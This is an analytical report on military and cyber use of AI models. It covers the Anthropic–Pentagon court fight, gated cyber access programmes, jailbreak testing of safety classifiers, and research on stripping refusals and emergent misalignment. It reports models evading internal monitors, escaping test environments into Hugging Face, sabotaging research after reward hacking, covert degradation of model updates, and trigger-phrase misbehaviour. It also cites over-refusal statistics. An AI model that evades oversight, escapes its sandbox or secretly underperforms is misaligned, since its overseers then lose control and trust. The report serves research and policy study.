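Training a model to refuse less doesn't remove the contract's restrictions on its use. In the Anthropic dispute, the department had already been using Claude Gov, a more permissive variant, since March 2025. The negotiations failed over two sentences of usage policy, not over the model's behavior.

The Northern District of California found that the policy for defense work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov's only monitoring safeguard gave prompts a risk score that Anthropic couldn't see, and the safeguard couldn't block anything. This contradicts thezvi's account, which says classifiers could stop requests and Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. An undisputed court declaration is better evidence than a post based partly on private sources, so the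 safeguards around Claude Gov were probably weaker than that account suggests.

The Pentagon could therefore have used Claude Gov for a forbidden purpose without Anthropic being able to intervene. It still had reasons to care about the policy's wording, because a breach would give Anthropic grounds to end the agreement or withhold the next model. A breach would also put the contractors that supply Claude in a difficult position, since they had accepted the same policy.

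Anthropic defended its two exclusions partly on technical grounds. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He wrote that Anthropic based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not trying to second-guess the department on operations.

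The reliability argument is good, and the judges' remarks about black boxes support it. If a model is too unpredictable to trust with a support task, it is certainly too unpredictable to choose targets alone. But the argument doesn't fully settle who decides when to use a model. Armed forces routinely test unreliable equipment and write their own rules on when to use it, and the department could claim the same right here. A limit based only on reliability should also end once the models become reliable enough.

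Anthropic had political and moral reasons for its limits as well as concerns about reliability. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible in surveillance, and the company said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The department is right that Anthropic wanted some say over lawful uses, but "veto" is too strong a word for a term that the customer can reject by choosing another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it wanted to switch.

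An any-lawful-use term settles only the complaint about permitted uses. It lets the customer ask for anything legal, but a safety-trained model may still refuse. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks includes the term, and OpenAI says the models keep their safety training. A company could also supply a helpful-only model under a contract that restricts its use, so the department has to negotiate refusals and permitted uses separately.

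### The vendor changes the next version

The government's account of this risk changed during the litigation. In his memorandum and in a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. His declaration of 24 March discussed only the risk in model updates. By the final briefs, the government had conceded that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, and said that real-time access was not its "true concern".

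The remaining worry is the government's argument that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behavior before delivery to suit the company's own moral and policy views. Each new Claude model completely replaces the old one, and neither the customer nor the vendor can tell from the weights everything the model will refuse. A company that disapproved of a certain kind of operation could train the next version to do that work badly or not at all, and the department might not notice until it needed the model for such an operation.

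Lin answered that the department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, and that the department controls when it installs a new version. The tests use prompts that resemble real uses, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises them. The department's lawyers offered no evidence that the testing was inadequate, and in court they cited no findings from an audit of the installed models.

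These answers work well against an accidental change, such as a new version that refuses more intelligence work than the last. They are less convincing against a deliberate one, because testers can only try the situations they think of. But the government never gave a concrete reason to expect sabotage, and Lin pointed out that many other suppliers of defense software could also slip an unwanted function into an update.

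A fork trained by the vendor doesn't resolve this complaint, because the vendor still does the training. It may even make a hidden change harder to catch, because only the agency would use the fork, whereas millions of other users might notice a strange new refusal in a shared model.

The department could instead keep an old version and miss later improvements, or obtain the right and the means to retrain the model itself. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the department needs AI systems that can be modified and upgraded when necessary, and says its strategy for acquiring the rights to do so has been conflicted. Customers already have that control with an open model.

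Anthropic's defenders also reply that the department accepted more vendor control from OpenAI. OpenAI says it runs the classifiers itself under its agreement. A vendor-run classifier can block a request in the middle of an operation, which is the power that Michael feared and that Anthropic didn't have.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, the department can't object to vendor control as such. But there is little public evidence for the arrangement. Lin's order mentions only a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had "allegedly agreed to", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". The department could also answer that OpenAI had accepted the any-lawful-use term and so had less reason to use its classifiers against a lawful mission. That argument is about which company to trust, and Lin concluded that trust was the only Anthropic-specific factor left in the government's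 case.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and each allowed a challenge in a different court. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, but a month later the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
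| Kind of risk the law covers | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Unreliability that the department reasonably fears, even without malice |
| Main reason the department acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | Unlawful, along with the wider bans on Anthropic | Exclusion from defense contracts upheld |

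Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise undermine it. Lin read this as aimed at hidden attacks, and reasoned that a company doesn't become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms and asking how the customer uses its product. She added that the department could still choose another vendor.

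She also found that the official reasons looked like a pretext. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, not from the official negotiating the contract. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed the company that "we are very close here" on a new agreement.

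The D.C. Circuit majority did not dispute that § 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic lacked one. An Associated Press report on myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". They held that § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The wording of § 4713 leaves some room for this reading, since it refers to "any person" rather than an adversary and includes the risk that the person may "manipulate" a product's design.

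The majority focused on how Anthropic trains its models. Katsas cited the company's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop the model from performing certain tasks. From this he concluded that the department could reasonably fear further changes to Claude's design that would block work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract.

The premise is correct, since whoever trains a model partly decides what customers can do with it. The conclusion is less secure, because the restrictions under negotiation were contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority had to infer that a company that trains some refusals into its products might also train in these particular limits against the customer's wishes. Its evidence was the refusals at one agency and the questioned operation, and both are fairly weak.

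Every developer of safety-trained models builds restrictions into them, so the appeals court's reasoning could apply to other suppliers. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain* reports that the majority relied on both Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. A vendor that accepts a contract term allowing any lawful use is therefore probably safe from the same treatment, even if its model still refuses some requests. Offering a permissive fork gives little legal protection to a vendor that rejects the term, because the vendor could train the refusals back in.

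In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read § 4713 as requiring the same malicious intent as § 3252, and wrote that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her distinction makes practical sense for contract terms, which the customer can read and reject before relying on the product. It works less well for trained refusals, because a vendor can disclose that they exist without being able to say exactly when they will occur.

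The courts disagreed over free speech because they read the government's motive differently, not because the statutes differ. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a term the department considered essential. Michael's memorandum supports both readings, since it lists the contract terms first and the press statements later. Lin's case also included the orders from Trump and Hegseth, whose insults and sweeping bans are hard to explain as a contract decision.

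Lin and the D.C. Circuit also differed on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Lin found that it had none before the government acted. The D.C. Circuit thought prompt notice and a later chance to contest the exclusion were enough. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) said it received the notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination until 19 March.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. The panel delayed the effect of its decision, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That probably makes little difference to Anthropic, because the court had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case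 continued. In California, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans, so other agencies can still buy from Anthropic and defense contractors can still use Claude for their other business. Steptoe noted in October that the department had not yet posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly.

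## How does gated access to one model work, and how well does it hold?

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has more public documentation than any comparable gate. It serves cybersecurity defenders rather than armed forces, but both groups make requests that look criminal without context. The program began on 5 February 2026 alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). It is now called Daybreak, and NATO's communications agency uses it.

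In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced expanded access for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. The company wrote that it did not think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described this as a shift from restricting what the models can do to verifying who uses them. Anthropic was then giving Mythos Preview, its strongest cyber model, to only about 40 organizations. OpenAI was not yet offering the most permissive tier to US government agencies, but by late November it had a separate application route for governments.

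### From application to first request

An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. OpenAI also requires at least two secure ways of signing in. One must use a physical security key, a small device the user needs at login, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. The applicant must then verify their identity. Passing every check doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity.

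An organization may have to describe its security work, the tasks it wants help with and the workspace it will use. Buying OpenAI's services does not entitle it to access.

Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables the program for particular employees or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must also turn on reduced refusals, which are off by default. Until then, approved users get the same refusals as everyone else.

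Customers may not resell access or build the model into products for outsiders. Defense contractors often supply AI inside their own software, as Palantir does with Maven, so they would need a different arrangement.

To use the newest variant, GPT-6 Cyber, a customer also needs separate approval for that model and must connect from a network address on an approved list. If OpenAI doesn't retain the customer's prompts, the customer must also set up a safeguard called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI had warned in April that it might limit permissive models where it can't see how customers use them, which is the case on many military networks.

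### What approval unlocks

Daybreak has two tiers above ordinary access. Blue is for defensive work such as finding flaws in a company's own code and analyzing malware. Red is for authorized attacks on systems the customer owns or has permission to test. By the end of November, OpenAI offered the following:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only |
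| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard refusals | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | Standard refusals | Standard refusals, with some exceptions | Reduced refusals |
| Models trained for cyber work | No access | No access | Access, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Vetting doesn't lift every restriction. OpenAI said in May that its safeguards would still block credential theft, stealth, malware deployment, persistence (keeping access to a computer after breaking in), and the exploitation of other people's systems.

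OpenAI's accounts of what Blue removes don't quite match. In August, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) said Blue removes the system-level guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests. The later help page says most existing safeguards still apply. Both could be true if Blue turns off the cyber classifiers but leaves other classifiers and account monitoring in place.

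Removing the classifiers makes little difference to how often the model completes the most sensitive requests. In OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

One request was for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts saved browser cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without Blue, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

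The half-point gain from Blue shows that the refusals on this test came almost entirely from the weights. However, OpenAI chose the requests, and they are harder than the everyday defensive work Blue is meant for. Vetting can make a clear difference on easier work, as in OpenAI's earlier example of a vetted GPT-5.5 user who got a demonstration of a published flaw. But a company that has trained a model to refuse to write attack code can't supply that code just by letting vetted users past a classifier.

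### A fork behind the gate

OpenAI solved this problem by training a separate variant that refuses fewer requests, which it has served to the top tier of its gated program since April. The program therefore combines the two designs. Customers must pass vetting to use the variant, and it runs on servers where OpenAI can monitor their use and close their accounts.

GPT-5.4-Cyber came first. It refused fewer requests and could examine a compiled program for malware or flaws without its source code. In May, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI meant it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

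OpenAI also tried to make the later variants more skilled. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws and build attacks from them. The results were mixed, since ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on a test that included writing up vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra released in November, is a clearer improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, including those Astra does not refuse.

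Anyone who gets past the gate now reaches a model that is more capable than the public one, as well as less likely to refuse requests. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its risk framework, up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In its own research, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

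ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a benchmark called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber's only failure was an exploit it could not get to work remotely. One failure at 95% implies about 20 tasks, so the exact percentage doesn't mean much, but the gap between the models is obvious.

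OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope its users set. In one test, the company placed a vulnerable service within the model's reach but outside the permitted targets. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the service alone in 99.93% of runs, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it went out of scope about once in 1,400 runs rather than once in 18. Like its predecessor, it still accepted nearly all attack requests. These figures are OpenAI's own, and a real network contains many more targets that could draw the model out of scope than a test does.

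Maintaining a fork takes ongoing work. OpenAI released four cyber variants between April and November, and it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, about nine months after the preview began. A military office that takes a year to approve a model would not finish approving this one before OpenAI withdrew it.

### One model, two configurations: Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which share weights but differ in their safeguards, are closer to gated access in the strict sense. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.1 in September. According to Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, the company applies the differing safeguards through a configuration layer at runtime, separately from the weights. Anthropic can move a customer from Fable to Mythos by changing a setting, without any training.

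Gated access only works if Anthropic hasn't trained the shared model to refuse the work, the way OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* describes Mythos 5 as fine-tuned for alignment but not designed to be "safe for general use". Anthropic has probably trained fewer cyber refusals into the weights than OpenAI has, and relies on classifiers to keep the general public from using the model's cyber abilities.

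OpenAI has therefore put its main restriction in the model itself, while Anthropic has put its main restriction in the classifiers. OpenAI's ordinary models refuse advanced cyber work even when the classifiers are off, so the public product has a second barrier, but Red customers need a separate variant. Anthropic can serve both groups from the same weights and has only one model to test, update and repair, but Fable's cyber restrictions depend much more heavily on the classifiers working.

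Anthropic gives approved defenders access to Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* describes the project as run with the US government. If so, one part of the government was helping to distribute Anthropic's most capable cyber model while the Pentagon was excluding the company from defense contracts.

### GPT-6 Astra's restricted functions

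GPT-6 Astra is restricted both by its training and by controls outside the model. Before the release, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and had added monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorized activity. Access for advanced cyber work would go first to a group of testers, then to defenders through Daybreak Blue.

The second step has gone more slowly than that plan suggested. In late November, most Blue customers still had standard refusals on Astra, and only those whose organization also had Red approval could get reduced refusals. OpenAI said it was working to extend them more widely.

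Many defenders were unhappy with refusals before Astra came out. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that they faced high refusal rates across the leading AI models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage because attackers can use open models with the guardrails removed.

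They have a point, since gated access only restrains people who need the gated model. The disadvantage depends on how close the open models are to Astra in capability. If the open models are far behind, a defender with a restricted Astra may still do better than an attacker with an unrestricted open model, at least on tasks its restrictions allow.

### How well the classifiers hold

Anthropic published the best-known early results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. It then invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to answer a range of forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, no one found a technique that got the model to answer most of the questions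 in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

That test used an early version of the classifiers. A later version was more practical. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that needs less computing and refuses fewer requests than the older one. A classifier that uses little computing screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The second classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because the older system missed some attacks by examining answers in isolation. Anthropic reported that the new system needed one-fortieth of the computing of a single large classifier reading every exchange. It refused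 0.05% of production traffic and resisted attacks well in more than 1,700 hours of attempts.

Those papers mainly covered questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons, which few ordinary users ask. Cybersecurity is harder to separate from normal work because attack code and defensive code look alike. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi calls the Fable 5 classifiers overeager. They trigger in just under 5% of sessions, up to a hundred times the rate in the paper, though the two rates aren't fully comparable because the Fable 5 figure counts sessions and covers several subjects.

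The Hacker News (2026) reported two tests of the Fable 5 cyber classifier. In Anthropic's test, which included no attempts to evade the classifier, it kept the model from making any progress on offensive tasks. In the other test, an outside partner found that Fable complied with none of its harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or avoiding detection, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

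The outside test is more informative because the testers were trying to get past the classifier. But it used single requests and published techniques, which Anthropic could have prepared for. A patient attacker can divide a job into parts that each look harmless, or find a new way to disguise a request. Neither test shows how well the classifier would hold up against a skilled team working for weeks, such as a foreign intelligence service.

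OpenAI arranges its classifiers in stages too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes the resulting layers:

- One set of classifiers watches the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing). If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer for a further check.
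- A fast filter looks for cyber or biology content in every conversation.
- A slower model, trained to reason about safety, then judges what the filter has flagged.

Computing demands are still an issue with the newest models. OpenAI began monitoring all outside use of Astra in which the model operates other software, and it acknowledged a "significant compute cost". This monitoring is meant to detect misbehavior by the model rather than by the user. It may become less reliable, since OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to.

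A safeguard can also fail because nobody applied it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environments and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. It ran those tests with full knowledge of how the attack had worked, which makes them easier to pass. Even if OpenAI is right, those safeguards didn't stop the incident because the models' activity never went through them.

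OpenAI also had the industrial security firm Dragos test its safeguards with permissive Daybreak Red models in a controlled laboratory. The requests escalated from mapping a network to extracting sensitive data and operating devices without permission. OpenAI said it refined GPT-6 Cyber's safeguards after the tests, so Dragos presumably found gaps.

### False alarms

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when real misuse is rare. If a public service handles one million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, it receives 100 such attempts a day. The table assumes that the classifier catches 95% of them. The number of false alarms depends on how often the classifier flags harmless requests. The table uses the two published rates, 5% and 0.05%, as a convenient range and treats both as rates per request. Its last row is for a military cyber unit with 10,000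 requests a day and the same rate of misuse.

| Service | Harmless requests flagged | Misuse flagged per day | Wrong flags per day | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, cautious classifier | 5% | 95 | About 50,000 | 99.8% |
| Public, precise classifier | 0.05% | 95 | About 500 | 84% |
| Military cyber unit, precise classifier | 76% | About 1 | About 7,600 | 99.99% |

The cautious classifier is tolerable if a flag has mild consequences, as on Fable 5, where a wrongly flagged user gets an answer from an older model. It is much less practical if a person has to check each flag. At two minutes per flag, checking 50,000 flags a day would take about 1,700 hours, the work of some 200 people. Checking the precise classifier's flags would take about 20 hours a day, the work of three people, although five out of six of those flags would still be wrong.

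The precise classifier performs terribly in the unit's row. It looks for requests for offensive work, such as writing an exploit, and flags 95% of them, whether they come from the unit or a criminal. If 80% of the unit's legitimate requests are for such work, those flags cover 76% of all its legitimate requests.

Bayes' rule shows why the result changes so much. The odds that a flag is right are the odds of misuse before the flag, multiplied by how much more often the classifier flags misuse than legitimate work. That ratio is 95% to 0.05%, or 1,900, on the public service, but only 95% to 76%, or 1.25, in the unit, so a flag there gives the reviewer almost no new information.

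Training the classifier better wouldn't help much, because authorized and unauthorized operations in the unit can produce the same text. The difference lies in the operator's orders, which aren't part of the classifier's input. On a public service, by contrast, engineers can study the mistaken flags and train the classifier to tell a student's homework from an attack.

A vendor serving a cyber unit would have little choice but to switch off the cyber classifier for it, as OpenAI says it does for Blue customers. The vendor can leave the classifiers for other subjects on. A cyber operator has no more reason than anyone else to ask how to grow a pathogen, so a flag on that request would be as informative as it is on the public service.

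To catch misuse within cyber work, the check has to compare the model's next action with what the unit is permitted to do. OpenAI moves toward this by advising Daybreak customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorized, and to use a review mode that evaluates risky actions before the model carries them out. A military unit could load its approved targets into a similar system, but someone would have to keep the list current and accurate. The list would probably also be classified, so the vendor might be unable to see it or judge whether a blocked action was a real violation.

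## What changes in a model when its refusals are trained away?

Researchers can remove most of a model's refusals cheaply, and the model keeps nearly all of its knowledge. The side effects are harder to predict. A model trained to answer almost everything can become less accurate, and some kinds of harmful training also change how a model behaves in unrelated conversations. Most of the public evidence comes from open models, because outsiders can modify them and measure the result. AI companies have published much less about their own unrestricted variants.

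### Knowledge stays when refusals go

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures the safety gap, the difference between what a model does with its safeguards in place and what it can do once someone removes them. The tests covered two families of open models, including Meta's Llama-3 in five sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

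The team measured knowledge with a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The team measured compliance separately, with openly dangerous requests, and multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The Llama models were then fine-tuned on just 51 harmful requests, each paired with a helpful answer. The original models typically complied with less than 5% of requests about biological weapons. With their safeguards removed, they complied with up to 95%. Accuracy barely changed, and still ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

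The gap between the scores of the safety-trained and retrained versions grows with model size because larger models know more. If two retrained models both comply with 90% of requests, the one with 55% accuracy scores 0.50 (0.90 × 0.55) and the one with 85% accuracy scores 0.77. If their safety-trained versions comply with 5% of requests, they score 0.03 and 0.04, so a company that tested only those versions would see almost no difference between the models.

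The formula probably understates the gap in knowledge between the largest and smallest models, since guessing alone gets 25% on questions with four options. After a correction for guessing, the largest model's score is about twice the smallest's. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate the danger, because a model that can pick the right option may not be able to guide someone through building a weapon.

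Fine-tuning the models to stop refusing also made their answers to harmless trivia questions worse, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the larger models lost less. The team also edited the tendency to refuse directly out of the weights, without further training, and answer quality stayed about the same. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from fine-tuning rather than from the loss of refusals.

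*Jinx* reports similar results for ten other open models. Zhao and Dong's helpful-only variants refused between 0% and 3% of 100 harmful prompts. The paper calls the loss of general ability minor, which is fair for some models. The 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 81.6% on a mathematics test before the change and 81.3% after. The 8-billion version fell from 75.0% to 63.3%, although the test had only 64 problems.

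Neither study tested whether the altered models still keep to an assigned task, ask before taking a risky step, or stop when told to. The studies show that a model can lose its refusals without losing much knowledge, but they don't show that the rest of its behavior stays the same.

### Refusals on military questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models refuse questions that soldiers might ask. The paper comes from EdgeRunner AI, a vendor of military models that benefits if customers believe ordinary models refuse too much. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. They chose realistic and common questions that a model was likely to refuse, so the results don't show how often soldiers would encounter refusals in everyday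 use.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded, blank or lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI's open model) | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (gpt-oss-20b trained for military work) | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |
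| EdgeRunner 20B with refusals edited out | 69.5% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

The standard models differ so much that a customer's need for a fork depends heavily on which model it starts with. DeepSeek R1 answered almost as many questions as EdgeRunner's edited model. Developers have since replaced most of these models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

Some of the failures would be easy to fix. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave blank answers to 12.8% of the questions, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to guardrails outside the model. A vendor could turn those guardrails off for a military customer.

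Training on military material doesn't necessarily reduce refusals. EdgeRunner had already tuned gpt-oss-20b for military tasks, which added to the model's knowledge of the subject, but it still refused as often as the original.

The researchers then edited the refusals out of EdgeRunner 20B, using the same general approach as the direct edits in the *Safety Gap Toolkit*. They made versions ranging from lightly to heavily edited and tested each on military tasks and general questions. The table shows changes from the unedited model's scores.

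| Share of the 221 questions answered | Average change on military tasks | Average change on general tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (unedited) | – | – |
| 39.2% | −0.1% | −0.9% |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% (most heavily edited) | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Removing the first two-thirds of the refusals reduced accuracy very little, but removing the rest reduced it a lot. Beyond a certain point, heavier editing damaged the model so much that it answered fewer of the questions.

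The average drop in scores conceals large differences between subjects. The version that answered 93.1% of the questions scored 28% lower on personnel matters and 24% lower on the C-130 transport aircraft, but only 4% lower on cyber questions. The researchers read the new mistakes and found no major pattern. The model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often. A mechanic would notice if the model refused to answer, but might well follow a wrong instruction.

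Another drop in performance suggests that the edits affected more than refusals. The version that answered 69.5% of the questions scored 13% lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, while its score on school mathematics barely changed. The researchers did not investigate the cause, so it is only a guess that declining a request and contradicting a common belief depend partly on the same features inside the model.

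The EdgeRunner researchers conclude that a military model should be post-trained from start to finish without any data that teaches refusals. They did not build such a model for the study, and the conclusion suits EdgeRunner's business. They also say that military models should keep many other safety behaviors and lose only those that prevent soldiers from carrying out a mission.

These results come from one fairly small model and one editing method, so the accuracy loss may be much smaller when a large company trains its own fork. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber rarely refuses attack requests and still outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks.

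### Can permissive training spread?

A model can learn more from fine-tuning than its trainers intended. In the best-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment because narrow training had changed the model's behavior far outside its subject.

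For a defense customer, the control experiments matter more than the 20%. In one, the user asked for the same kind of flawed code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. Another tested a model fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. It complied with harmful requests far more often than the flawed-code model did, but it rarely gave misaligned answers to the eight questions. So losing its refusals doesn't necessarily make a model generally hostile, and a model can become hostile while still refusing many harmful requests.

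Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Betley's team reported rates as high as 50% when it published its work in *Nature* in January 2026.

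In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect in models without prior safety training too. They also report that a few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to largely reverse it. A vendor that tested for the problem could therefore treat it with fairly little data.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) suggests why the class assignment made a difference. In the study, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training went on to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage research. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior did not appear. A model seems to learn different things from the same act depending on whether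 the training presents that act as a betrayal or as permitted work.

Training for lawful military work looks more like the examples in which users asked for flawed code for a class than the ones in which the assistant hid the flaws. The user openly asks for help with targeting or an exploit, and the assistant provides it competently, so the model doesn't learn to deceive the person it is working for. A fork trained on such data therefore seems unlikely to become hostile in the way the model trained on hidden flaws did.

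Some lawful military work involves deceiving an adversary, such as writing messages under a false identity. A model fine-tuned on examples of this work could learn that deception is acceptable in general, particularly if the examples leave out who ordered the work and who the target is. A developer in a hurry might skip the military context and fine-tune on generic harmful requests, as the *Safety Gap Toolkit* did. That would remove the refusals without training the model to treat a soldier's request differently from a criminal's.

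Poor-quality data is a further risk. Turner's team produced misaligned models by training them on bad advice, so training on military answers with many errors might make a model misaligned as well as inaccurate. Occasional honest mistakes are probably much less harmful than consistently dangerous advice. No public study appears to have trained a model on realistic military data and then checked its behavior on other subjects.

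Such a check would have to resemble the conditions of use. Betley's team also trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular trigger phrase appeared, and the model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present. If every example in a military training set carries classification markings, the markings could accidentally become a trigger. A test on plain, unmarked prompts might then miss any misaligned behavior the model had learned.

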